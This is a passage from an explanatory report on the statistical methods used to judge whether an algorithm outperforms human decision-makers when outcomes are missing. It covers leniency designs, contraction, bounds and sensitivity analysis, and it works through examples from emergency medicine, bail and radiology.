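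A person can be less accurate than a model overall and still know something the model doesn't, as the doctors in the bleeding study did. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* argues that anyone deciding whether to automate a task should ask whether human judgement would improve the best algorithm they could realistically use. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a way to test this. They group cases that algorithms can't distinguish, find the groups in which human judgement adds information, and use it only there. In their experiments, this improved predictions in some cases even where algorithms were more accurate than people on average.

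The critics are right that we can't assume people decided better because they knew more. But their evidence doesn't make the recorded outcomes safe to use, because people can do worse than a model and still choose cases well enough to distort its test. In the imaginary emergency department, a doctor who judged 80% of patients correctly caused slightly more harm than the best rule based only on the record. Yet in her log, sending everyone home still looked about half as dangerous as it was.

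### What a null result shows

Suppose an evaluator shuffles decisions between cases with identical recorded facts and finds that the real decisions were no better than the shuffled ones. If there were enough cases and the decisions didn't affect the outcomes, this is good evidence that people made little use of private information. The outcomes of patients the doctors sent home would then be a reasonable guide to what would have happened to similar patients they admitted, if those patients had been sent home too. The evaluator would still have to compare the model with the doctors, because the model may use the recorded facts worse than they do.

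Often there are too few cases for the test to detect extra information. When Alur and colleagues used 100 pairs of bleeding patients, only six pairs differed in both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes. The doctors were right in five of the six, but guessing would do at least as well about 11% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. An evaluator with only those 100 pairs might have concluded that the doctors knew nothing the model didn't, although the larger sample left almost no doubt that they knew more.

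A null result can also hide differences between people. If some judges make good use of what they know and others misuse it, the effects may cancel out. The test may also count a good decision as an error, as when a doctor admits someone who looks ill and treatment prevents any harm.

A null result also doesn't mean that the information the model lacked is worthless. Doctors on a crowded night shift may not have time to use what they see, but might use it well if they had ten more minutes for each patient.

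Lenders only learn whether an applicant would repay if they approve the loan, a problem called selective labels. So they usually can't run this test unless a more lenient officer has approved applicants like the ones a stricter officer refused.

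## Using strict and lenient decision-makers to recover missing outcomes

One doctor might admit a patient whom another would send home. If the two doctors see similar patients, the more lenient doctor's log contains outcomes missing from the stricter doctor's log.

In the imaginary emergency department, the doctor sent home 500 of 1,000 patients with identical records, and 19 came to harm. Suppose a colleague sees another 1,000 patients of the same kind and sends home all 500 who look well and 400 of the 500 who look ill.

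| | Sent home | Harmed at home | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict doctor** | 500 | 19 | 3.8% |
| **Lenient doctor** | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| **Difference** | 400 | 71 | 17.75% |

If the strict doctor had chosen at random among patients with these identical records, the extra 400 patients would have accounted for about 15 harms, but they accounted for 71. Allowing for sampling error, their risk was between about 13% and 23%, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The strict doctor was keeping patients in for a good reason that isn't in the record, and an evaluator can discover this without knowing the reason.

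The lenient doctor's log also refutes the developer's claim. The developer projected 38 harms if all 1,000 patients went home, but the log records 90 harms when this doctor sent home only 900.

The 17.75% is not the risk for patients in general, which is 11%. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show when such a calculation gives the general risk. With two doctors, their formula is:

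**risk = difference in the share of all patients sent home and harmed ÷ difference in the share sent home**

In this example, the result is (9.0% − 1.9%) ÷ (90% − 50%), or 17.75%. It would equal the general risk only if switching doctors changed patients' chances of going home by an amount unrelated to their risk. But the switch raises the chance by 10 percentage points for patients who look well and by 70 for patients who look ill, so the result mostly reflects patients who look ill. Chen, Li and Mao consider the condition too strong for many uses, and calculate a range when it doesn't hold.

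### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues turned the idea into a test for models, called *contraction*, in *The Selective Labels Problem*. It works as follows:

1. Among people who receive cases as if at random, find the most lenient one.
2. Take the cases that person let through, since the log contains all their outcomes.
3. Have the model rank those cases by risk, using only the record.
4. Remove the riskiest cases until the number left, as a share of the lenient person's whole caseload, matches a stricter person's release rate.
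5. Count the harms among the cases that remain, and compare them with the stricter person's harms per case handled.

Step 4 matters because anyone can reduce harm at home by admitting more people. When release rates are equal, a model can reduce that harm only by making better choices about whom to release.

To match the strict doctor, a model has to remove 400 of the lenient doctor's 900 patients. If the model has camera images showing who looks ill, it removes the 400 ill-looking patients, and 10 of the remaining 500 come to harm. That is fewer than the strict doctor's 19, so the comparison correctly favors the model. A model that has only the identical records must remove 400 patients at random, which leaves 50 harms, so the comparison correctly favors the doctor.

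The estimate of 50 harms is still too low. A model that sent home 500 of the full 1,000 patients at random would cause 55. The lenient doctor had already admitted 100 ill-looking patients, and contraction counts the benefit of her decisions as the model's. Rambachan and colleagues explain that contraction returns one value from the range that the data allow. Here the lenient doctor would have admitted about 50 of the random model's 500 patients, and their outcomes at home are unknown, so the data allow anything from 45 to 95 harms.

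### The New York bail study

The best-known use of contraction is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail decisions. Its data cover about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

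A separate check, called contraction, used observed outcomes instead of estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers grouped judges by leniency, started with the defendants whom the most lenient group had released, and used the algorithm to choose whom else to jail. The algorithm did better than the stricter judges when it jailed the same share of defendants.

Contraction partly corrects for what judges saw in court and the algorithm didn't. Suppose strict judges jail some defendants whose files suggest low risk because they seem aggressive in the courtroom. Lenient judges release some similar defendants, whose later crimes count against the algorithm if it would have released them too. But if a defendant seemed so dangerous that even the lenient judges jailed him, contraction can't count any crimes he would have committed if released.

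Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions from the file. Following that model would have led to less crime than the judges' real decisions did. This suggests that, on average, whatever made judges depart from their usual response to a file added more noise than insight, which fits the evidence from bail overrides in the previous section.

### Are the cases really comparable?

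The comparison fails if the two doctors see different kinds of patients. Suppose only 300 of the lenient doctor's 1,000 patients look ill. She sends home the 700 who look well and 200 who look ill, and 54 come to harm. The extra 400 patients she sends home, compared with the strict doctor, would seem to account for 35 of those harms. That is a rate of 8.75%, about half the correct figure.

Evaluators usually check for this problem by comparing the recorded details of each decision-maker's cases. That check would find nothing here because all the records are identical, so the evaluator has to learn how the hospital assigns patients to doctors.

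*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025), a guide to studies of this kind, explains that some institutions assign cases randomly to be fair, while in others a shift rota has nearly the same effect. The assignment is often random only within a group. The US patent office, for example, first sorts applications by technology, so a fair comparison is between examiners in the same specialist unit during the same period.

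The choice of decision-maker must also affect the outcome only through the decision. If the lenient doctor calls her patients the next morning, she may prevent some harm. The evaluator would then underestimate the risk of sending the same people home under the strict doctor, who doesn't call.

Small caseloads cause another bias. If each doctor has ten patients, one decision moves her release rate by ten percentage points, and the doctor who seems most lenient may have had patients who looked well. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend calculating a decision-maker's leniency separately for each case, using only their other cases. For contraction, an evaluator could identify the most lenient doctor from half of the cases and count harms in the other half.

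The doctors also need to differ enough in how many patients they send home. If the lenient doctor had sent home 520 patients instead of 900, the estimated risk for the extra 20 would have a margin of error of about 60 percentage points.

### When skill differs

The method works best if strict and lenient people differ only in how much risk they accept. The lenient doctor should then send home everyone the strict doctor would, and some others. Economists call this *monotonicity*. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that it means everyone ranks the cases in the same order, which is unlikely if some people are better judges than others.

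*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) found large differences in skill among radiologists deciding whether patients had pneumonia. If the radiologists had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often should have missed fewer cases. *Selection with Skills*, an early summary by Chan, reports that they instead missed more cases among the patients they cleared.

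This happens because radiologists seem to regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm. Those who are less able to tell ill patients from healthy ones diagnose more people to be safe, but still miss some who are ill. Differences in skill can explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses. Chan and colleagues warn that studies based on who handled each case can be highly misleading if they ignore these differences.

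In an emergency department with the same pattern, the less skilled doctor would admit more people. Suppose the strict doctor judges 80% of patients correctly, while the lenient doctor recognises everyone who looks well and also sends home 100 who look ill:

| | Well-looking sent home | Ill-looking sent home | Harmed at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict, less skilled doctor** | 400 | 100 | 28 |
| **Lenient, more skilled doctor** | 500 | 100 | 30 |

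The lenient doctor sent home 100 more patients and had only two more harms, so the extra patients seem to have a risk of 2%. An evaluator who applied that rate to the 400 patients the lenient doctor admitted would project 38 harms if everyone were sent home. This is the same mistaken figure that the developer announced, and the true number is 110.

Contraction also fails. If a model with no predictive ability removes 100 of the lenient doctor's 600 patients at random, 25 of the remaining 500 come to harm, compared with 28 of the strict doctor's patients. The model therefore appears 11% safer than a doctor who is right four times in five. If it chose 500 of the 1,000 patients at random, 55 would come to harm. The model appears safer only because the lenient doctor had already made most of the difficult choices.

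Courts can have the same problem. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of three judges who each decide whether 600 negligent and 400 careful people are liable for an accident:

| | Negligent people held liable | Careful people held liable | All held liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | 570 | 20 | 590 |
| **Judge 2** | 420 | 120 | 540 |
| **Judge 3** | 330 | 180 | 510 |

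Judge 1 looks the harshest but wrongly holds the fewest careful people liable. In the example, being held liable raises a careful person's chance of future negligence from 10% to 20%, and suppose it has no effect on negligent people. Judge 1 holds 160 fewer careful people liable than Judge 3, so 16 fewer of them become negligent. A researcher who knew only the totals would see more findings of liability and less negligence under Judge 1, and might conclude that liability makes people more careful, when its only effect here is to make some of them less careful.

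Evaluators can look for unequal skill by comparing decision-makers with the same release rate. If two doctors each send home 500 similar patients, and one has 19 harms while the other has 28, they probably rank patients differently. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe a formal version of this test and add their own, which checks for impossible results. If the strict doctor in the example had guessed, 55 of the 500 patients she sent home would have come to harm, against 30 of the lenient doctor's 600. The extra 100 patients would then account for −25 harms. But this kind of test catches only gross violations, and the misleading 2% would pass. A failed test may also mean that the patients weren't comparable.

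Some courts offer more direct evidence because several judges rule on the same case. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sigstad, which found that judges on such panels often ranked cases differently, but not enough to substantially bias estimates based on leniency. This is encouraging for courts but weaker evidence about radiology, where Chan and colleagues measured large differences in skill.

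### Cases that nobody lets through

Even when people are equally skilled, every kind of case needs some chance of going through, including kinds that only a person on the spot could recognise. Chen, Li and Mao include this *overlap* condition in their framework. The first lenient doctor meets it because she sends home 400 of the 500 ill-looking patients. But if some patients had blue lips and every doctor admitted them, nobody would know how such patients fare at home. A model with no data on lip colour might send them home, and contraction would never count the harm.

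Contraction also can't rate a model that is more lenient than every person in the log, because it can only remove cases, not add them. The first lenient doctor sent home 90% of her patients. To rate a model that sends home 95%, an evaluator would need outcomes for at least 50 patients the doctor admitted. For a model that sends everyone home, the evaluator knows only that it would cause at least the 90 harms already in the doctor's log.

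This limit affects the New York claim about jailing 41.9% fewer people. That policy would be more lenient than the average judge, so contraction can test it only if some judges released defendants at as high a rate. Otherwise the result depends on estimates for people whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

Rambachan and colleagues note that some researchers extend the trend across decision-makers to an imaginary one who lets everyone through. In the first example, applying the 17.75% risk to the last 100 patients gives about 108 harms in all, close to the true 110, because those patients resemble most of the extra 400. If 60% of the last 100 would have come to harm at home, the true total would be 150, but the estimate would still be about 108.

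*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* takes another approach and assumes that cases experts consistently refuse would have ended badly. This is reasonable when the experts agree because they recognise real danger. But if they share a prejudice against certain loan applicants, the method would record those applicants as defaulters and penalise a model that treated them fairly.

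### Which fields have suitable data

Medicine often suits this method. Rotas can assign similar patients to different doctors, and *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (2016) finds that doctors differ in how readily they would order a scan for the same patient. The heart study in the previous section compared shifts in a similar way. Hospitals can also follow some outcomes whatever the doctor decides. The main danger is that doctors differ in skill, so an evaluator should check whether those who admit or test more people miss fewer illnesses.

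Lenders can supply such data if they pass applications to the next available officer and the officers approve different shares of them. Many lenders don't assign applications this way, because applicants choose a branch or already know an officer. Officers may also offer different amounts or interest rates, which affects whether the same borrower can repay. An evaluator would need to compare loans on similar terms, or treat the terms as part of the decision. The method still wouldn't show whether applicants who turned down the lender's offer would have repaid.

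In content moderation, a shared queue could send similar posts to strict and lenient reviewers, as long as the platform doesn't route them by language or difficulty. The lenient reviewers would leave up some posts that strict reviewers would have removed, and later user reports or confirmed fraud could show which ones did harm. This would help with scams, but for hate speech someone would still have to decide whether the post broke the rules.

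Ordinary crash comparisons don't need this method, because crashes appear in the record whoever was driving. It could help with supervised systems, where a driver who takes over prevents us from seeing what the software would have done. Drivers who wait longer before taking over are the lenient decision-makers, and their trips show what the software does in more of these situations. But owners choose their own cars and journeys, so Tesla's customer data don't provide a fair comparison between strict and lenient drivers. A company could assign its test drivers to routes at random, but any responsible driver would take over if the car were heading towards a child, so the outcomes in those cases would still be missing.

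## Bounding the difference when outcomes are missing

A hospital may have only one doctor's log and no lenient colleague to compare her with. An evaluator can still calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest values of a quantity that the data and any stated assumptions allow.

In the imaginary emergency department, the developer's model would send all 1,000 patients home. The doctor also sent 500 of them home, and those patients cancel out of the comparison because both sides treat them identically. The difference comes from the 500 patients she admitted. Hospital harmed 25 of them, and nobody knows how many would have come to harm at home. If *r* is their risk at home, then:

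**model's extra harms = 500 × *r* − 25**

Without assumptions, *r* could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the model could cause anywhere from 25 fewer harms than the doctor to 475 more. This range includes both the developer's projection of six fewer and the true figure of 66 more.

If a model also admitted some of the patients the doctor sent home, there would be a second unknown, because the log doesn't record how those patients would have fared in hospital. The evaluator would then need a range for each.

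### The break-even risk

The model is safer than the doctor only if *r* is below 5.0%, about 1.3 times the 3.8% risk among the patients she sent home. An evaluator can publish this break-even figure without estimating *r* and leave readers to judge whether *r* is likely to be lower. Rambachan and colleagues call the equivalent figure a "breakdown" level.

Most readers will find a count of people easiest to judge. The developer could write, "Our model is safer only if fewer than 25 of the 500 patients the doctor admitted would have come to harm at home." The report should then give the same figure as a risk (5.0%) and as a multiple of the observed risk (1.3).

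It should also give the sampling error. With only 19 harms at home and 25 in hospital, the break-even multiple could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.4. At the lower end, the claim would fail even if the admitted patients would have been somewhat safer at home than the patients the doctor sent home.

A break-even multiple of 1.3 is so low that a doctor with little medical skill could exceed it. A doctor who is any good at recognising illness will admit patients who are much more likely to come to harm at home, and the patients this doctor admitted were 4.8 times as likely. The claim would have been much harder to dismiss if the break-even multiple had been 10.

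### Cases that cancel

The patients who cancel out of the difference in this example all had known outcomes, so removing them did not narrow the range. Cancelling helps most when both sides hold back the same people, because nobody knows what those people would have done.

Guerdan and colleagues built their method on this idea. They sort cases by the human's decision, the model's decision and the outcome that would follow if the case went through. The evaluator always knows both decisions, but knows the outcome only when the human let the case through.

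In the 943 Dane County bail hearings without the risk score (the PSA), for example, the judge demanded cash bail from 238 people. The PSA also recommended cash bail for 149 of them, but not the other 89. An evaluator might work out a range for each side's errors and subtract one range from the other. Anywhere from none to all of the judge's 238 demands may have been mistakes. The PSA's errors are equally uncertain, because they depend on the same 238 people. Subtracting the two ranges therefore gives a range 476 errors wide, or about 50 percentage points.

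Much of that width is impossible because its extremes count cash bail for the same 149 people as a mistake by the PSA but a correct decision by the judge, or the reverse. Bounding the difference directly removes this contradiction. For each of the remaining 89 people, exactly one side made a mistake, so the range spans 178 errors, or about 19 points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range further by using the hearings at which the judge did see the score. In those hearings, the judge demanded cash bail against the PSA's recommendation only 7.4% of the time, compared with 9.4% without the score. Because the score was shown at random, we can also use the outcomes in one group to learn about the other. This reduces the width to at most about 15 points.

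The gain depends on how the evaluator measures performance. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it grows with the uncertainty about people whom both sides held back. It disappears for measures that exclude those people, such as the share of released defendants who reoffend.

### Narrowing the range with an assumption

Nobody believes that every patient the doctor admitted would have come to harm at home. An evaluator can therefore narrow the range by setting limits on *r*:

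| Assumed risk at home of the admitted patients | *r* | Model's extra harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 0–100% | −25 to +475 |
| At least that of the patients sent home | 3.8–100% | −6 to +475 |
| One to two times that of the patients sent home | 3.8–7.6% | −6 to +13 |
| One to five times that of the patients sent home | 3.8–19% | −6 to +70 |

The third range is the narrowest, but it is only as reliable as the assumption behind it, and it doesn't contain the true figure of 66.

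With real data, the evaluator sets limits, for each kind of record, on how much the risk of admitted patients could differ from that of similar patients who went home. For example, admitted patients with chest pain might have one to three times the risk, while those with a sprained wrist might have almost the same risk. The evaluator multiplies each limit by the number of such patients whom the doctor admitted and the model would send home, and adds the results. Guerdan and colleagues show that many kinds of assumption can supply these limits, including ones that rely on comparing strict and lenient decision-makers.

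An outcome that the hospital records for everyone can also help bound the difference. Suppose 10% of the admitted patients died within a year. Among the patients who went home, death within a year matched harm in 97% of cases, meaning that both happened or neither did. If the match would have been equally close for the admitted patients had they gone home, *r* must be between 7% and 13%, and the model would cause 10 to 40 extra harms. Rambachan and colleagues describe this kind of assumption, which is risky here because admission may have prevented some deaths and because the match may be worse among sicker patients.

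### The marginal sensitivity model

Other methods limit how strongly private information affected people's decisions. The *marginal sensitivity model* does this with a single number, Γ (gamma), which is at least 1. Let *D* be 1 if the doctor sends a patient home and 0 if she admits the patient, let *X* be the record, and let *U* be the private information. In the form used by Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding*, the model is:

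**1/Γ ≤ [P(*D*=1 | *X*, *U*) ÷ P(*D*=0 | *X*, *U*)] ÷ [P(*D*=1 | *X*) ÷ P(*D*=0 | *X*)] ≤ Γ**

The first square bracket contains the odds of going home given the record and the private information, and the second contains the odds given the record alone. The assumption is that private information multiplies or divides the odds by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, private information did not affect the decisions.

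In the emergency department, the doctor sent half the patients home, so given the record alone, the odds of being sent home were even. The odds were 9 to 1 for patients who looked well and 1 to 9 for those who looked ill, so Γ = 9 for this doctor.

Guerdan and colleagues use a result by Rambachan and colleagues to turn Γ into limits on the missing outcomes. The risk among people held back must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the risk among similar people let through. These limits support the developer's claim only if Γ is below about 1.3. An evaluator who chose Γ = 2 would get a range from 16 fewer harms to 13 more, which excludes the true difference. With Γ = 9, the range runs from 23 fewer harms to 146 more, which includes the true difference but doesn't show whether the AI or the humans are safer.

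Bounding the difference directly also lets a conclusion hold at a larger Γ. In simulated data, Guerdan and colleagues compared how well two policies found the people who would have the outcome. With their method, they could tell which policy was better up to a Γ of 2.3, compared with only 1.4 when subtracting separate ranges.

Rambachan and colleagues prefer to set limits on outcomes, because it is hard to say how an unrecorded factor affected other people's choices years ago. Several people may also have shaped the same decision, as when a bank offers a loan and the applicant turns it down. A doctor can say how much sicker she would expect admitted patients to be more easily than she can say how much their appearance changed a colleague's odds of admitting them.

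### Choosing a value by comparison with recorded factors

Researchers often choose Γ by *benchmarking*. They leave out one recorded factor at a time, as if it were unrecorded, and calculate how much it changes the odds of the decision.

Baitairian and colleagues did this for right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to measure its performance. Among 5,735 critically ill patients, those who had the procedure were less likely to survive 30 days, even after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences. The range began to include no effect at a Γ of about 1.15 to 1.2, depending on the method. The benchmark values for the recorded factors ran from 1.07 to 35.6, with a median of 1.63, and only eight were below that threshold. An unrecorded factor no stronger than a typical recorded one could therefore explain the result.

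The same paper gives an example from breast cancer. Among 686 patients, those who had tamoxifen as well as chemotherapy went longer without a recurrence. The break-even Γ at five years was between 1.35 and 1.58, depending on the method. An expert had judged any unrecorded factor to be weaker than tumour size, but tumour size had a benchmark value of about 2.05, so a weaker factor could still overturn the finding.

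Benchmarks can't show how strong an unrecorded factor is. In the emergency department, all the records are identical, so every recorded factor has a benchmark value of 1, while the patients' appearance, which is unrecorded, has a value of 9. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) warns that benchmarks don't limit how strong the unrecorded factor could be unless researchers make the strong assumption that it resembles the recorded ones. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) explains that, in the marginal sensitivity model, this means assuming that leaving out the unrecorded factor causes the same worst-case error as leaving out the recorded factor it is compared with. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) also cautions against using benchmarks to rule out confounding.

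*Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) points out that leaving out one factor at a time can mislead when several are similar. If a hospital records blood pressure three times, dropping one reading changes almost nothing, so an evaluator should drop all three together. The paper also warns that researchers could pick weak factors to make a finding look robust.

Their own method makes the benchmark part of the assumption, which is that unmeasured confounding is at most some multiple of measured confounding. The calculation includes the uncertainty in the estimate of measured confounding, and that uncertainty can change the conclusion. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) gives an example about how a child's death affects a surviving sibling's education. The unrecorded factor was whether the child who died had been disabled, and the benchmark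 was whether the mother had given birth as a teenager. The comparison became inconclusive once the researchers used confidence limits.

### A health programme

Guerdan and colleagues applied their method to a programme that offers extra care to high-risk patients. Doctors decided whom to enrol after seeing an algorithm's risk score and dealing with the patient. The researchers asked what would happen if an algorithm alone decided, enrolling everyone whose predicted medical costs were above a cut-off.

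They used about 48,000 synthetic records, which other researchers had released in place of the real ones to protect patients' privacy. The synthetic records preserve the averages of the original data and the way its variables move together. Doctors had enrolled only about 1% of the patients. Outcomes were missing for the rest, so the range was uninformative without strong assumptions. The researchers therefore kept all 452 enrolled patients and drew 2,000 of the others at random, which raised the share enrolled to about 18%. They set Γ at 1.2.

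The researchers compared the share of patients left out of the programme who were correctly left out. The algorithm alone did worse than the doctors on this measure in the full sample. The range for the difference excluded zero for every group except White patients under 65, for whom it was unclear which policy was better. When the researchers instead calculated a range for each policy and subtracted one from the other, they could reach a conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over. The algorithm alone also had a higher expected loss if missing a sick patient was counted as ten times as bad as enrolling a healthy one.

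This is a good demonstration of the method but weak evidence about the programme. The records were synthetic, and the researchers had greatly increased the share of enrolled patients. A Γ of 1.2 is also low, since it assumes that whatever doctors learned from patients changed the odds of enrolment by no more than a fifth. A larger value would widen all the ranges, and some might include zero again. The researchers say the findings are not a conclusive assessment.

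### Conclusions that hold whatever is missing

Some comparisons have a clear winner even in the worst case. In a draft dated October 2026, Liu and colleagues show how to find such winners among algorithms. Wherever an outcome is missing, they assume that the existing algorithm's decision was correct, which is the assumption that most favours it. An alternative that still makes fewer errors must be better, whatever the real outcomes were.

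Suppose doctors sent home 800 of 1,000 patients with similar records, and 40 came to harm. An existing algorithm would admit all 1,000, which would be a mistake for the 760 who were fine at home. A proposed algorithm would send all 1,000 home. We don't know how the 200 patients the doctors admitted would have done at home, but even if all of them needed a hospital bed, the proposed algorithm would make only 240 mistakes.

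Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning to two groups, such as men and women. If the existing algorithm fails their test, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and doesn't increase the difference in how often each group gets a particular decision. They also calculate the minimum improvement in accuracy that the alternative guarantees.

The method could help a regulator decide whether a lender or hospital should replace its algorithm. It doesn't test whether an algorithm is safer than people, because it compares two algorithms that use only the record. It also requires some observed outcomes, both good and bad, for every type of record. The researchers have not yet published an application to real data.

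Other recent work makes bounds easier to calculate. *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (2025) treats the bounds as solutions to an optimisation problem, so researchers don't need to derive a separate formula for each new question. Baitairian and colleagues extended an earlier method to outcomes measured as the time until death or relapse, which matters when harm appears slowly. In one simulation, their method took under two minutes, compared with nearly 13 hours for an older method, and generally gave narrower bounds.

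### When the range is too wide to guide a decision

A range from 25 fewer harms to 475 more seems useless to a hospital that has to choose. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that ranges without added assumptions tend to be uninformative. A manager may understandably prefer a single estimate, even one that rests on an untestable assumption.

The bounds are wide because outcomes are missing, and a single estimate only hides that uncertainty. If plausible values of *r* lead to opposite decisions, the hospital can't decide from the log and needs a trial. The bounds also show that the trial has to measure how patients like the ones this doctor admits would fare at home.

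That answer is less helpful to a hospital that can't run a trial or has to decide before one ends. But even a wide range can be informative if it is lopsided. Adopting the model could cause up to 475 extra harms but prevent at most 25, so a cautious hospital would keep the doctor. A range from 200 fewer harms to 200 more would give no such guidance.

Honest ranges are not always wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only the assumptions guaranteed by their trial's design to show that the PSA alone did worse than the Dane County judge. In the emergency department, the first lenient doctor's log narrows the range to between 46 and 146 extra harms, which is enough to reject the developer's claim.

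### Choosing assumptions before seeing the results

An evaluator who sees the results first can keep adjusting Γ until the range excludes zero. To prevent this, the evaluator can take these steps in advance:

1. **Count the disagreements.** Find out how many people the humans held back and the model would let through. This needs only the two sets of decisions, so the outcomes can stay sealed.
2. **Ask people who do the work.** Staff who haven't seen the outcomes should say how much riskier they would expect the people held back to be than similar people let through. They should give a lowest and a highest multiple, with reasons.
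3. **Choose the benchmarks.** List the recorded factors to leave out, keep similar ones together, and explain why the unrecorded information might resemble them.
4. **Define the verdicts.** Say which ranges would support the claim, which would refute it and which would leave it open.
5. **Give the plan to someone outside the project.** A regulator or journal can hold a dated copy.
6. **Publish every range.** Report the range with no assumptions, the range under the chosen limits and the break-even figure. Label any assumption that changed after the results came in.

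Suppose the emergency department's nurses say that admitted patients would be two to five times as likely to come to harm at home as patients with the same records whom the doctor sent home. When the evaluator then looks at the outcomes and finds the 3.8% risk, those limits put *r* between 7.6% and 19%. The model would cause 13 to 70 extra harms, so the claim fails. If the nurses had said one to five times, the range would have run from six fewer harms to 70 more, and the evaluator could not have decided whether the claim was true.

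## Running a trial with a fair human baseline

A trial can show how the patients the doctor admitted would have fared at home, which the emergency department's log could not. It can still mislead if the participants, or the people judging their errors, know less than the participants would at work.

### Which baseline, and what each side sees

As with the nurses' telephone line, the right baseline depends on the decision the trial will inform. A trial can include both the matched-information and full-information baselines, and the gap between them shows how much the extra information helps the humans.

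Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a trial of this kind with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's hospitals. Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether she also saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, and whether she saw an AI's predictions. The AI, called CheXpert, had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image. Varying two things at once gives four conditions:

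| | Without the AI's prediction | With the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **X-ray only** | Matched-information baseline | Does advice help people who know no more than the AI? |
| **X-ray and history** | Full-information baseline | Does advice help people who know what they would at work? |

Radiologists differ so much in skill that comparing one group with another would have taken a huge and expensive sample. Each radiologist therefore worked under several conditions. Most (159) read 60 patient cases, 15 under each condition, in random order. Another 33 read each of their 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier answers. The other 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

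The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality, and their error was the distance between each estimate and the correct answer. Having the history reduced this error by 4.0%. The average error was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the improvement was a little under one percentage point. The radiologists could therefore use information the AI lacked, but the benefit was small compared with the differences in skill among them. The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists.

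Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although it moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes that explain this pattern. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. If a radiologist and the AI both respond to the same shadow, the AI's agreement adds less than a second opinion based on separate evidence would.

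A formula that combined the two sources properly would have done better. The researchers combined the AI's predictions with estimates that radiologists had made using the history but not the AI, and reached an AUC of 0.88, higher than 86% of the radiologists. They conclude that until radiologists learn to combine the two, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI. A trial that tested only radiologists with AI advice would have shown neither the AI's strength nor the value of the history.

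Volunteers in a study may try less hard than people at work, which would make the AI look better. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this by offering some radiologists a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. They also compared the participants with the radiologists who had originally reported on the same patients, and found similar accuracy. Any evaluator who recruits people to read old cases can make the same comparison if the original decisions are on file.

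This trial still provided only a written history. That is close to full information for radiologists, who often work remotely and never meet the patient, but an emergency doctor would also need to examine the patient in person.

### Who judges the errors

Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, to read all 324 cases. The specialists saw the history as well as the X-ray. An abnormality counted as present if the average of their five estimates was above 50%.

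Giving the specialists the history was the right choice. If the specialists had seen only the image, a radiologist who correctly used a patient's cough to tell pneumonia from cancer might have looked mistaken. The researchers acknowledge that this choice makes the test harder for the AI, which had no history. That is fair if the hospital cares about the correct diagnosis, but it means the AI's score does not measure only how well it reads images.

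The history may have influenced the radiologists and the specialists in the same way. If a treating doctor wrote "probable pneumonia" for a patient who didn't have it, the note could push a radiologist and all five specialists towards the same wrong answer, and the history would appear to have helped. So the 4.0% improvement shows that the history brought radiologists closer to expert opinion, which probably, but not certainly, brought them closer to the truth.

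A later test that didn't depend on anyone's reading of the notes would settle this. The researchers could not use one because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the existing tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Instead, they repeated the analysis with other versions of the standard, including one based on the other participants' readings, and got similar results.

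In a trial on live cases, the evaluator can often judge decisions by their later outcomes instead of using a panel. If a panel is necessary, its members should see everything the better-informed side saw, but they should not know which side made each decision. In the urgent care study, the graders had only a transcript of the video visit and knew which plan was the AI's.

### Randomising the AI's advice

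In many jobs a person has to make the final decision, sometimes by law. An evaluator can still randomize whether that person sees the AI's advice, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did at bail hearings in Dane County. They also show how such a trial can measure the effect of advice even though some outcomes are missing.

Suppose the emergency department randomly divides 2,000 patients into two groups of 1,000, and the doctor sees an AI's advice for only one group:

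| | Sent home | Harmed at home | Fine at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without advice** | 500 | 19 | 481 |
| **With advice** | 550 | 20 | 530 |

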